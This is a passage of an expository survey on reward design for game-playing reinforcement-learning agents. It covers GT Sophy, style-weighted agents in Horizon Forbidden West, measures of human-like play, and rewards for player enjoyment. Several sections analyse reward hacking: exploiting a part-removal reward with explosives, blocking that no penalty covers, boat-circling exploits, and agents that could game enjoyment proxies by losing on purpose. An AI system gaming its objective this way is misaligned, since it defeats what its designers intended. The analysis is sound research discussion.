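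The same reward can produce sportsmanlike driving with one set of opponents and driving that is too aggressive or too timid with another, so the researchers chose the opponents by hand.

The researchers also chose the finished agent by hand. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in their skills. Automatic tests narrowed these down, and a committee studied the rankings, plots and videos to find the ones that seemed most competitive and best behaved. The finalists raced each other and then Polyphony Digital's test drivers, whose opinions counted in the final choice. The start at Sarthe was so chaotic that they used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that.

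In the exchange that Nature published, one reviewer objected that human expertise had gone into every part of the system, from the reward to the choice of the final model. The researchers answered that an imprecise idea like sportsmanship made human judgement necessary. That seems right, but it also means that GT Sophy's conduct in the races is not evidence about what the reward alone would produce. The committee discarded some policies that had learned from the same reward.

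### Style as a setting

The makers of GT Sophy had to fix the balance between speed and caution before training, which took 7 to 12 days on about 20 PlayStations. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, describe a later Sony project in which the user can change the balance while the agent is playing. The reward at each step is

$$r(s,a;\theta) = r_{\text{task}}(s,a) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i\, r_{\text{style}\_i}(s,a).$$

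The first term rewards the task and never changes. Each r_style_i is the reward for one style, and θᵢ is its weight. The program draws new weights at the start of each training episode and gives them to the policy as part of its input, so the policy learns to act under many different rewards. After training, a user can change the style by changing the weights, without retraining the policy.

Giving the agent the weights as an input removes much of the work of searching for them, because a designer can train once and then try as many settings as they like. Roy and colleagues had to train a new agent for every combination of penalties they tried.

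The main test was in Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game in which the heroine, Aloy, fights animal-like machines with a spear, traps and a range of projectile weapons. The task reward pays for damage to the enemy and subtracts 500 if Aloy dies or leaves the combat area, with a few small penalties for things like letting the enemy go off screen. The researchers wrote 18 style rewards:

- one for fighting hand to hand (melee) and one for using traps
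- six for particular weapons
- seven for damage done while the enemy is in a given state, such as burning or frozen
- three for removing particular kinds of part from the machines

A default style with all weights at zero and a "No Skykiller" style, which puts a negative weight on the agent's favourite weapon, brought the number of styles to 20.

With 18 styles, a single battle provides little experience of most of them. The program therefore reuses each recorded step by calculating the reward it would have earned under four other randomly drawn sets of weights. For example, a spear attack may earn a lot under the melee weight but nothing extra under the trap weight, and the policy can learn from both. Win rates and style scores both fell significantly when the researchers left out this recalculation.

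The researchers trained five agents and tested each one in every style against 19 kinds of machine in three places, with ten battles for each combination, or 57,000 in total. The agents mostly did as requested. When asked to use a particular weapon, they dealt at least 98 percent of their damage with it. When the user requested a different weapon in the middle of a battle, the agent took 3.5 steps on average to switch, less than a second of play.

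### The price of a style

The agent won 99.8 percent of its battles with no style requested, and 97 percent when it was forbidden to use the weapon it used most. Other requests lowered the win rate further. For five of these, the researchers also trained specialist agents, each on a single style. In the table below, the style score is the share of damage done in the requested way or, for the canister request, the share of canisters the agent removed.

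| Style | Style score | Win rate | Specialist's style score | Specialist's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melee | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Damage while the enemy is stunned | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

The melee specialist won only slightly more often than the general agent, so most of the lost wins seem to come from fighting powerful machines with a spear, not from making one network learn 20 styles. The canister specialist did worse than the general agent on both measures. Capobianco and colleagues suggest that practising other styles can help an agent explore and form a better picture of the game.

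The researchers also varied the weights gradually for six of the styles. As they raised the melee weight, the win rate fell from nearly 1.0 to 0.4. This is much lower than the 0.83 in the table, which is an average over all 19 machines with the weight close to its maximum. They don't explain the difference, and may have used harder opponents when varying the weight. A designer can use such a curve to decide how many wins to give up for a style. In Gran Turismo 7, an agent told to save fuel or tyres could go up to 60 percent longer before a pit stop, but each lap took two to three seconds longer.

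The Gran Turismo agent also has a setting for aggressiveness. The user chooses how much room the agent should leave around other cars, up to two metres lengthways and one metre sideways, and the agent loses reward when it comes closer than that. With small margins it passed more cars, won more often and had more collisions. With large margins it backed away when others approached, as the early GT Sophy had. The user can now adjust the balance that took the original researchers many attempts to find, but someone still has to decide which setting a steward would accept.

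### Asking for a result instead of a weight

Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble (2022) had given the policy its own reward weights a year earlier, in *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation*, using a small turn-based shooting game. They point out that the available styles may not include the ones people actually use, and that even if they do, it is hard to know which weights produce them. A designer who sets a weight of 2 on shooting can't tell from that number how often the agent will shoot.

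The newer agent from Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues instead takes a target, measured against recorded statistics from human players. If the designer sets the target for shots to −1.96, the agent tries to shoot as rarely as the 2.5 percent of players who shoot least. It earns reward for moving its own statistics closer to the target. The researchers claim only that the agent's totals resemble those of people, and say its moment-to-moment play may not.

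*UBCL* (Cilan and Özgövde, 2025) used no human data. Its agents played a two-against-two game of collecting and fighting, with randomly drawn targets for six statistics, including aggression, mobility and distance from the teammate. An agent trained only to score played in a single style. One given reward weights as input mostly played in extreme styles, while the one given targets played in a wide range of styles, including moderate ones. It was least accurate on distance from the teammate, which also depends on what the teammate does, and it tended to move more than requested.

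A target makes a style easier to specify, but the designer still has to choose what to count, and an agent can reach the target count in a way the designer didn't intend.

### Explosives and the part-removal reward

Something similar happened in Horizon Forbidden West, where machines carry shields, weapons and canisters that a player can knock off. The three part-removal styles rewarded the agent whenever a part of the right kind came off, whether the agent detached it or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire explosive spikes from the Skykiller, which often removed several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this a crude strategy. The agent removed more than twice as many parts as it did in other styles. The style score also counts removed parts, so the designers could not have detected the problem from a high score.

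If the designers wanted machines stripped of their parts by any means, the reward was correct and the agent found a good method. If they wanted careful aim, the agent was hacking the reward, and the obvious fix would be to reward only detached parts. They could also ask for part removal while putting a negative weight on the Skykiller. But the agent rarely practised more than one style at a time, and this combination was not among the 16 pairs of styles the researchers tested.

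The size of the reward seems to have caused a second problem, battles that timed out. Within these styles, removing one part counted as much as 1,000 points of damage to such parts, while the weakest machine, the Burrower, has only 95 points of health. In one set of 1,140 battles with Burrowers, the agent never lost, but 57 ran for 20 minutes without a result. The researchers think the agent was chasing the machine, looking for the perfect shot. This is plausible for weak machines, which an ordinary hit might kill before the part comes off. It can't explain every timeout, since the largest number, 66, came against the machine with the most health.

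### Broad and narrow terms

The failed blame rules in Gran Turismo covered too few events, so the agent could hit other cars without a penalty. The part-removal reward covered too many, so the agent could collect it without the kind of play that the designers may have had in mind. This suggests that designers should define penalties broadly and rewards narrowly, because an agent can exploit any event that a penalty misses or a reward wrongly includes.

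A broad penalty also punishes innocent behaviour, such as being hit from behind, and if it is large, the agent does best to keep away from everyone. GT Sophy's developers kept theirs small and added larger penalties for clear faults. A narrow reward may be so hard to earn that the agent rarely receives it in training and learns little from it. Two projects from one company are also weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers tested only the collision penalties by removing the broad term and comparing the results.

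Even a broad penalty covers only the kind of event it is defined for. Before the July event, Polyphony Digital's drivers faced aggressive blocking as well as crashes, but no term in GT Sophy's reward penalises blocking. The passing term encourages it, because the agent loses reward when an opponent gains ground. The collision penalties discourage only the blocks that risk contact, so the people who choose the final policy must deal with the rest. In the 2026 version, agents with small margins kept the lead by blocking more aggressively, and they also had more collisions.

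## Human-like play: what it means and how it is measured

Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues built shooting-game agents that resembled people in their totals, but not necessarily from moment to moment. An agent can be human-like in one sense and not in another, so the term means little unless researchers say what they measured.

### Four meanings of human-like

Researchers who call an agent human-like may mean any of four things:

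- Observers can't tell its play from a person's.
- It predicts what a person would do next in a given situation, as researchers have tested in chess and Go.
- Over whole games, its behaviour varies as much as people's does, and in the same ways.
- It keeps within human limits on perception, reaction time and movement.

Human-like play can mean passing for a person or predicting a person's moves, and rock-paper-scissors shows the difference. Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025), in *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, point out that every throw in that game is equally good, so an observer has no basis for telling a program from a person. A program that throws at random would pass for a person, but it would predict a particular person's next throw no better than chance.

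An agent can also respect human limits and still play strangely, because a cap on its speed need not change which strategies it prefers. Without a cap, DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar sometimes reached 900 or even 1,500 actions a minute, while human players reach 600 at most. DeepMind then capped its rate to make matches against people fair, as Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) recount in *Towards Human-Like RL*.

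An agent that learns to predict people's actions may still not look human. *Towards Building Human-like Smart Agents in Modern 3D Video Games* (Sun, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares several agents in the shooter PUBG Mobile. One was a *behavioural clone*, a policy that learns to predict the actions people took in recorded games. Another learned short stretches of behaviour from people and then used reinforcement learning to choose among them. Thirty experienced players and developers watched the agents and drew up categories of natural and unnatural behaviour. The clone scored 1,210 for reversing without reason and 174 for getting stuck, while the second agent scored 24 and 4. The second agent also won all of its 1,000 test rounds, while the clone won 82 percent. However, the paper gives no counts for human players, so we can't tell whether either agent reversed as often as people do.

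Matching the variety of human play is harder still. Suppose a game has ten forks, and six players in ten always go left while the other four always go right. An agent with no memory of earlier forks predicts players' choices best by always going left, which is correct 60 percent of the time, but it then never plays like those who go right. If it instead goes left with probability 0.6 at each fork, it matches the overall proportions but mixes left and right turns in almost every game, which none of the players do. To reproduce both kinds of player, the agent has to remember which way it went first.

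### The navigation Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The *Human Navigation Turing Test* applies this idea to movement in a video game. A judge watches two clips side by side, one of a person and one of an agent heading for the same place, and picks the one that navigates more like a human would in the real world.

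In *Navigates Like Me*, Milani, Juliani and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three agents in a team combat game with the combat removed. Each agent started on an island, jumped across to the main map and ran to one of 16 possible goals. Two of the agents, which came from earlier research, earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal and lost reward for dying and for each step. The *symbolic* agent received a numerical description of its surroundings, and the *hybrid* agent also received an image.

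Milani and colleagues noticed that these agents swung the camera wildly, often ran into walls and sometimes moved more slowly than expected. They built a third agent that was the same as the hybrid except for a wider choice of turns and three shaping terms:

- a penalty for changing the camera angle by more than a set threshold in one step
- −0.05 for hitting a wall
- −0.01 for covering less than 220 units of map distance in one step

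The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so these penalties were small. The agent could turn by six angles to each side, from 18 to 90 degrees, whereas the older agents had only three.

The researchers recruited judges online and showed each one six pairs of clips. A judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which they picked the human player.

| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Result |
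|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 0.83 | 0.67 to 1.00 | Fail |
| Hybrid | 50 | 0.83 | 0.83 to 1.00 | Fail |
| With added penalties | 92 | 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 | Pass |

An agent passes if the interval includes 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing. The typical judge spotted the older agents in five out of six pairs and the new one in three. By the end of training, all three agents could reach the goal in about 12 seconds, so skill doesn't explain the difference.

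An agent passes under this rule if the judges show no clear ability to tell it from a person. Passing is easier with fewer judges because the interval is wider, but the number of judges does not seem to have decided the outcome here. When Milani and colleagues repeatedly cut the 92 judges to 50 at random, the agent passed every time. A more serious limit is that all the judges in a study saw the same six pairs, so the pass rests on six short clips of the agent, however many people watched them. The researchers also changed the reward and the available turns together, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties.

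### What the judges looked for

Judges explained their choices, and Milani and colleagues sorted 395 of the explanations by the reasons they contained. The most common reasons were how smoothly the character moved, how it responded to its surroundings and whether it seemed to have a goal. Smoothness made up about 40 percent of the reasons for calling a clip human-like and 49 percent of those for calling one not human-like.

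The judges who correctly identified the human player more than 80 percent of the time tended to cite smooth movement as a sign of a human. Less accurate judges more often cited it as a sign of a machine, perhaps because they expected an AI to move perfectly. If agents become smoother than people, smooth movement will start to be a correct sign of a machine. Familiarity with games had no measurable effect on accuracy.

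The judges also interpreted the question differently. It asked about the real world, but the researchers found that only 2 of 53 sampled explanations clearly concerned real-world movement, such as an objection that a person would be hurt by jumping from that height. Another 11 concerned the way people control a game character, and the remaining 40 were unclear. One judge thought a character was human because it bumped into a wall and then corrected itself, as a distracted player might, but the new agent had lost reward in training for this behavior.

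In other studies, participants give ratings instead of choosing between two clips. In *Cautious Curiosity*, Zhou, Machado and Harteveld (2023) gave a Super Mario Bros. agent a curiosity reward based on a finding that people are most curious when the gap in their knowledge is moderate. A hundred participants watched videos and found this agent more believable than the others compared.

A program can also judge whether a player is human. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to separate people from bots in Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift, a turn-based combat game. It received the last 250 states of each game, including maps of the units and running totals such as damage to a player's own side. Of the players it labelled human, 87 percent were human, and it identified 81 percent of the humans in the data. A network given this much of a game may detect differences that people miss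 in a short clip. But most of its training data came from the game's own AI player, so it may have learned to recognise that bot rather than human play in general.

### Penalties for shaking and spinning

Ho and colleagues assigned numerical penalties to two habits that make agents look odd in 3D games. *Shaking* is rapid switching between left and right. To measure it, they count the changes of direction in the last eight actions and divide by seven, the maximum possible. For example, the sequence left, right, pause, left, left, pause, right, right has three changes, so the penalty is 3/7. *Spinning* adds a penalty of 1 for every full turn.

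A fixed penalty for both can stop the agent learning the game, because some turning back and forth helps it find things. So the weight on the penalty depends on how well the agent is doing:

$$r' = r - \Lambda\,(C_{\text{shake}} + C_{\text{spin}}), \qquad \Lambda = W\cdot\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{V_{\text{avg}} - V_{\text{th}}}{h}\right)$$

Here r is the game's own reward, V_avg is the average score over the last ten episodes, and V_th is a threshold that the researchers suggest setting at 80 percent of the best score an unpenalised agent achieved. The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and h sets how steeply. Early in training the weight is near zero, so the agent learns to score. As its score passes the threshold, the weight rises towards its maximum, W. Aytemiz and colleagues similarly proposed improving style only above a minimum level of performance.

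The main test was Banana Collector, in which agents gather yellow bananas and avoid blue ones. Ho and colleagues found that agents trained with the adaptive weight scored slightly less than an unpenalised agent but shook much less and hardly ever spun. The agent trained with a constant weight of 1 scored lowest of the agents. It almost stopped shaking, but by the end of training it spun about as much as the unpenalised agent. Eight people, who played 80 games in total, also rarely spun. They shook about as much as agents trained with a variant of the adaptive method, but scored lower than all the agents.

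The method did less well in a game where the agent must find a hidden platform. The agent finds the platform by looking around, but a run of good scores raised the penalty. The agent then looked around less, and its score fell again.

Tests on a larger set of games confirm that the effect on score varies. Lin (2025), in *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, penalised shaking and spinning in 14 games, and the penalty the agents incurred fell by at least 84 percent in every one. Scores rose in five games and fell in nine. In a game about collecting good objects, the score rose from 6.1 to 7.4, but in a search for goal locations it dropped from 93.6 to 39.1.

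Lin also tried reducing the agent's reward whenever it returned to a situation it had been in during the previous eight steps, a penalty that needs no definition of shaking or spinning. This lowered the cost by 7 to 99 percent, but the 99 percent reduction came in a maze where the score fell from 16.6 to zero.

An agent that stood still would incur no penalties for shaking or spinning, so the penalties only make sense alongside the score. Neither project asked observers whether the agents looked more human. Ho and colleagues compared their agents with people only on the two habits they had penalised, so the agents may have differed from people in other ways.

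### Building play out of human movements

Instead of punishing unnatural movements, designers can leave the agent little opportunity to make them. *Macro action quantization*, a method by Guo and colleagues, restricts an agent to short sequences of actions that resemble those in human recordings. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network compresses each stretch of eight or nine human actions, together with the situation it began in, into a short list of numbers.
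2. The program replaces that list with the nearest of a small set of prototypes, 16 in most of the experiments.
3. A second network learns to turn a prototype and the current situation back into a sequence of actions like the original.
4. Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose prototypes, and the second network carries out each choice.

The agent still maximises reward, but only by combining human-like sequences. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (Luqman, Nizamani and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a hierarchical version that adds a layer of up to 64 finer prototypes. This version matches each human sequence first to a finer prototype and then to the nearest prototype in the original set. The policy also chooses among the finer prototypes.

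The tests used a simulated robot hand, not a game. The hand had to open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen and move a ball, with 25 human demonstrations of each task. In the table below, RLPD, IQL and SAC are reinforcement learning algorithms. A higher similarity score means the sequence of hand and object positions follows human recordings more closely. The last column gives the share of trials in which 22 evaluators mistook the agent for the person, so 50 percent would mean they could not tell the two apart.

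| Agent | Success rate | Similarity | Mistaken for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 0.11 | 0.16 | 24% |
| RLPD alone | 0.68 | 0.11 | 25% |
| RLPD, original method | 0.52 | 0.56 | 37% |
| RLPD, hierarchical | 0.61 | 0.62 | 43% |
| IQL alone | 0.14 | 0.21 | 13% |
| IQL, original method | 0.39 | 0.64 | 32% |
| IQL, hierarchical | 0.68 | 0.67 | 38% |
| SAC alone | 0.19 | −0.50 | 18% |
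| SAC, original method | 0.28 | 0.56 | 33% |
| SAC, hierarchical | 0.32 | 0.63 | 34% |

Restricting the agent made it more human-like with all three algorithms. It lowered the success rate only for RLPD, which was already good at the tasks. The other two succeeded more often with the restriction, presumably because human movements gave them a useful starting point. The hierarchical version's advantage over the original was smaller, and with SAC it was one percentage point in the human test.

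These rates make the agents look somewhat better than they are, because evaluators saw only clips from each agent's best five of 25 recordings, ranked by success and human-likeness together. Luqman and colleagues also report that one evaluator mistook a human recording for a machine's because the hand overshot its target twice. The person had been controlling the hand remotely, which makes movements jerkier, and an agent built from such recordings can reproduce that jerkiness.

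### People and agents in Bleeding Edge

Clips lasting a few seconds can't show whether an agent has the range of behaviour found in a human population. In *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, Sharma, Davidson and colleagues (2024) looked for that range in records of more than 100,000 games of Bleeding Edge, in which two teams of four fight and collect power cells. Their agent was a behavioural clone trained on 7,907 hours of human play to predict controller inputs from screen images.

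The researchers compared choices rather than individual button presses. For example, when a healthy enemy comes within range, a player can attack or run away. A program found every moment when both options were open and recorded which one the player completed. It did the same for exploring versus heading straight for an objective, and for playing alone versus playing near others.

Sharma and colleagues mapped how 123 people fought and explored over 637 games as one character, Daemon. Everyone ran away more often than they fought, but some fought much more than others, and people also differed in how much they explored. The agent almost always ran away, and its games did not fall into recognisable types based on how it explored. People playing Daemon were alone about 44 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for the agent.

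The comparison of variety is less fair than it looks, because the 116 "AI players" on the map were one-minute runs of the same network, while the human players were 123 different people. One person's games might look fairly uniform too. But the network had learned from a large population, and a faithful copy of that population would sometimes play like the fighters in it.

The example of the forks suggests one reason why it did not. The agent chose each action from a sequence of 128 images, which covers about two seconds at the recordings' 60 frames per second, unless it skipped frames. With such a short memory, it could hardly keep up an aggressive style throughout a game. The short memory would not explain why the agent spent so much more time alone, since on that measure it did not match even the human average.

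### Which humans, and what no human does

Even if an agent copied the population of players perfectly, the designer would still have to choose which kind of player a customer should encounter. Lin shows how much this choice can affect performance in a racing game, where he rewarded agents for reaching situations and taking actions that appeared in human demonstrations. An agent that learned from the best demonstrations averaged 35.5 seconds a lap, about the same as a professional. One that learned from over-cautious players averaged 52 seconds, slower than the average human's 41.9.

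Świechowski and Ślęzak expect an agent trained on everyone at once to play like an average of them. An average of cautious and reckless players may resemble neither, so training on everyone doesn't avoid the choice of whom to imitate. One person's style can also change. Of 23 people who had played Bleeding Edge often enough with two different characters, Sharma and colleagues found that 11 switched between mainly fighting and mainly fleeing when they changed character.

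Lin concludes that designers should define human-likeness by the behaviour it rules out. He argues, roughly, that human ways of playing overlap but share no single feature, so any positive standard will exclude some real people. However, certain behaviour, such as shaking the camera or spinning aimlessly, seems unnatural to nearly everyone. Designers can therefore rule that out and leave the rest open, without having to choose which humans to use as the standard.

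Penalising a list of unnatural behaviours is sensible advice for a first version of an agent, since a designer can write a penalty for shaking in an afternoon. But the list covers only what somebody has noticed, and an agent that avoids everything on it may be odd in some new way. The PUBG and Bleeding Edge clones learned from human recordings and still developed habits, such as constant reversing and playing alone, that a designer might not have thought to forbid.

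The other weakness is that people do things that look pointless or clumsy. Świechowski and Ślęzak describe a player in a Diablo game whose character left a trail of ice, and who might run about just to draw shapes with it. A penalty for returning to recent positions would discourage this. They also note that bots that never err look suspicious, and that bots that repeat the same error look worse, because people learn from their mistakes. A rule against errors would remove humanlike mistakes along with the mechanical ones.

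What counts as human-like depends partly on the agent's purpose. Milani and colleagues suggest that an agent for testing a game should move as if a human player were controlling it, while a character in the game's story should move like a real person. The testing agent might sidestep, for example, which players often do but people don't do when walking down a street.

### Looking human and playing as intended

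Designers could use the measures in this section to check for exploits if every agent that looked human also played as intended. An agent can play as intended without looking human. The two navigators that failed the Turing test did their task as well as the one that passed.

An agent can act much like a person and still fail at the task. With SAC and the hierarchical method, Luqman and colleagues recorded a similarity of 0.92 between the robot hand's actions and people's on the hammering task, but its success rate at driving in the nail was zero.

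That agent failed without exploiting anything, but an exploit could look just as natural. Suppose the CoastRunners boat had circled its lagoon at a steady speed without hitting anything. It would have avoided the penalties for sudden turns, collisions and slowness that were used to produce a human-like navigator, and in a ten-second clip it could pass for a boat taking a bend. The penalty for spinning might apply to each circuit of the lagoon, but it might also apply to each lap of an ordinary oval track. Statistics over a whole game would reveal the circling, unless the people in the recordings had used the exploit too.

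Measures of human-likeness are more useful for detecting tactics that people avoid. In Tactical Troops, Świechowski and Ślęzak watched a bot with two units left face an opponent with one. One of the bot's units stood between the other and the enemy, so the bot shot through it, killed both and won. The rules allow this, but people rarely do it because they don't like to harm their own side. A judge who saw the shot might well guess that a machine had fired it, and the shot would also show up in a count of damage to the player's own units. A judge who saw only a clip from earlier in the game might have noticed nothing unusual.

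## Entertaining play and what players enjoy

An opponent that plays exactly like a person can still be no fun. People stall when they are ahead and quit when they are behind, and an agent that copied them would do the same. Winning is no better a guide to enjoyment, since few people keep playing a program that always beats them. A studio that wants players to enjoy the game therefore needs to measure enjoyment separately from human-likeness and winning.

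### Stand-ins for enjoyment

A game program can't record how much fun someone is having, so researchers use proxy rewards that they can measure. An agent could raise any of these without making the game more fun.

| Stand-in | How researchers measure it | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Questions after each game | Let the player win, if people give higher ratings after a win |
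| Continued play | Share of players who finish or come back | Keep the player just short of a win, so that they stay out of frustration |
| Close results | How near the agent's win rate is to 50 percent, or the final margin | Lose half of its games on purpose |
| The player's own goals | The player's kills, points or items | Weaken each enemy and leave the last blow to the player |

Suppose a chess program that can beat anyone tosses a coin before each game. On heads it plays its best, and on tails it gives away its queen. It wins half its games against beginners and grandmasters alike, so judging by its win rate, it is evenly matched with everyone, even though every game is one-sided. Measuring the margin within each game would reveal this, but the program could get around that measure by letting the player catch up whenever it got ahead. The games would then be close throughout, but the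 program would still decide who wins.

Some players may not mind an agent that loses on purpose. A beginner might be glad of a few easy wins, and a parent who deliberately loses to a child isn't cheating anyone. Losing on purpose becomes an exploit when the designers wanted a real contest and the agent only produces results that statistically resemble one.

### Helping players reach their own goals

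In Honor of Kings, two teams of five fight to destroy the crystal in each other's base. For *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game, letting each vote for up to five goals. A high MVP score, which reflects a player's individual performance, got the most votes, ahead of winning. The other popular goals were taking part in team fights, collecting resources, and "highlights" (defeating several enemies in quick succession).

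Gao and colleagues started from Wukong, an existing agent that plays at least as well as the top 1 percent of players. Wukong had trained only in teams of agents, and as a teammate it might ignore a person or compete with them for resources. The obvious remedy is to add the player's goals to the agent's reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,G + \alpha\, G^H\,\big]$$

G is the agent's usual return, which comes from winning and from things like gold and kills. Gᴴ is the return from the player's goals, and α sets how much those goals count.

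An agent rewarded when its teammate achieved certain goals followed that teammate around for the whole game. This improved the teammate's participation and highlights, but the team won far less often. Gao and colleagues blame the way the reward assigns credit, since a good player achieves many of these goals alone and the agent receives the reward whether or not it helped.

Their alternative, *reinforcement learning from human gain*, has two stages:

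1. The original agent plays alongside a model of a human player, without learning anything new. A neural network learns to predict Gᴴ from each situation, which gives an estimate of what the player achieves without special help.
2. The agent then trains further. The *gain* from an action is the player's return after that action minus the first network's prediction. A second network learns the average gain in each situation, counting only cases where the gain is positive.

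Each action gets a score that tells the program whether to make it more or less likely:

$$A(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\Delta(s,a) - \hat{\Delta}(s)\big]$$

A is how much better the action is than the agent's usual play in situation s, judged by the agent's own return. Δ is the gain and Δ̂ is the average positive gain. Suppose the player would normally collect 5 points from some position, and helpful actions add 1.5 on average. If the player collects 7 after the agent's action, the gain is 2 and the bracket is 0.5. If the player collects 5, the gain is zero and the bracket is −1.5, so the agent gets no credit for points the player would have collected anyway.

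To preserve the agent's ability to win, Gao and colleagues used agent-only teams in half of the training games, with the player's goals switched off. They also tested a switch that makes the agent help only when it estimates that the team's prospects are above a threshold. Raising the threshold increased the win rate and reduced how much the agent helped.

The theory behind the method is weaker than it looks. Both subtracted quantities depend on the situation, not on the agent's actions. In the basic theory of this kind of training, subtracting such a quantity does not change the average direction of the updates, much as potential-based shaping does not change the best policy. In theory, therefore, the agent that follows people around and the agent trained on gains have the same objective. They can still end up different because the networks' estimates are imperfect and the training algorithm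 limits large updates. In 10,000 simulated games per agent, the one trained on gains won only slightly less often than Wukong. That is good evidence that the method worked in this game, but the objective does not rule out excessive following in other games.

### Tests with players

Gao and colleagues then tested the agent with 30 people, half from the top 1 percent of players and half from the top 30 percent. Each person played 20 matches with four teammates, which were either Wukong agents or agents trained on gains, without knowing which. The opposing team was always four Wukong agents and the human model. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to bring them closer to human ability. After each match, players rated their teammates and the experience from 1 to 5.

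| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with gain agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with gain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |
| Rating of the experience | 3.06 | 4.22 | 2.40 | 4.01 |
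| Overall rating of teammates | 3.06 | 4.19 | 2.65 | 3.95 |

With the new agent, the weaker group did better on all four of their own goals than the stronger group did with Wukong. Ratings rose by more than a point on a five-point scale, a large difference even for 30 people. The players also had a reason to care about winning, since the researchers told them to win as often as they could and paid $2 extra for each victory.

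The loss in wins is harder to estimate. The percentages are consistent with 150 matches per agent in each group, which would mean 78 wins versus 70 for the stronger players and 51 versus 45 for the weaker ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, though the simulated games also suggest a small loss.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement in ratings came from the gain calculation. Gao and colleagues excluded the agent that followed people around from these tests because it rarely won. The players therefore compared a helpful teammate with one that took no account of them, and might have liked any agent that did. They had also read beforehand that their teammates would help with their individual goals, which may have led them to judge the agents by that standard.

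Each match had only one human player, so no other person lost out when the agents gave up a monster or a kill to that player. If a team had two human players, both might want the same monster. Gao and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

### An opponent of the same strength

In a competitive game, a studio might instead aim for an even match. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, built a chess program, Allie, that tries to match its opponent's strength while playing like a person. It learned from 91 million fast games played on the website Lichess in 2022. The network receives both players' ratings and the moves so far, and produces three predictions:

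- the probability that a person would play each possible move, with resignation counted as a move
- how many seconds a person would think
- who will win

Allie's top choice matched the human move 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.6 percent for Maia, an earlier family of programs that also learned from human games. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with those of human players. It resigned in 86 percent of the positions where a person had resigned, and in only 0.1 percent of those where the person had played on.

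Predicting moves was enough for Allie to match players of ordinary strength but not experts. Against opponents rated above 2400, roughly grandmaster level, it scored only 11 percent when it chose moves from the predictions alone. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and the network made blunders they would have avoided.

Zhang and colleagues therefore added a search that explores possible continuations before each move. The number of continuations it tries is

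$$N = \lfloor c \cdot t \rfloor,$$

where t is the predicted human thinking time and c is a constant that makes N average 50. If a person would think for ten seconds in one position and two in another, Allie searches five times as much in the first. The search also stays close to the moves that people are likely to play.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues put four versions of Allie and a version of Maia on Lichess, where they played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The researchers sorted the games into bands 200 rating points wide and, for each band, compared the opponents' average rating with the rating the program's results implied. The table leaves out a version of Allie that always tried to play like a 2500-rated player.

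| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Implied rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie, equal search for every move | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, search based on thinking time | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

Under the standard rating formula, a side rated 49 points higher should score about 57 percent, and one rated 95 points higher should score about 63 percent. Most players would struggle to notice the 49-point gap without playing dozens of games.

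The coin-tossing program would do even better than Allie on this test, with no gap at all, but Allie's moves distinguish it from that program. With search, Allie's top choice still matched human moves 55.9 percent of the time, which a program that gave away its queen in half its games could not do. Aiming for close results is much safer when the designer also checks the moves that produced them.

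### What Allie's opponents said

In an optional survey after each game, 38.6 percent of respondents strongly agreed that they had enjoyed playing Allie, compared with 27.5 percent for Maia. The gap was smaller when they were asked whether the program played like a human, with 28.9 percent strongly agreeing for Allie and 24.8 percent for Maia. Players may therefore have enjoyed Allie more partly for reasons other than its human-likeness, and an obvious possibility is that its strength was matched to theirs.

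The survey can't settle this. Zhang and colleagues give the percentages but not the number of respondents, and players who enjoyed a game may have been more willing to answer. The survey also pools players of all ratings. Maia and Allie without search were both roughly even matches for players rated below 2100, so comparing only those players' answers would have shown whether people preferred Allie even when strength was about equal.

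Players' comments suggest what they valued. A player rated 1139 contrasted Allie with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which sometimes makes bizarre and catastrophic moves when weakened. The player said a novice might miss an attack on two pieces at once but would never give up a queen for no reason. A player rated 1640 liked that Allie resigned when a person would, and felt that it played worse when it was losing, as if demotivated.

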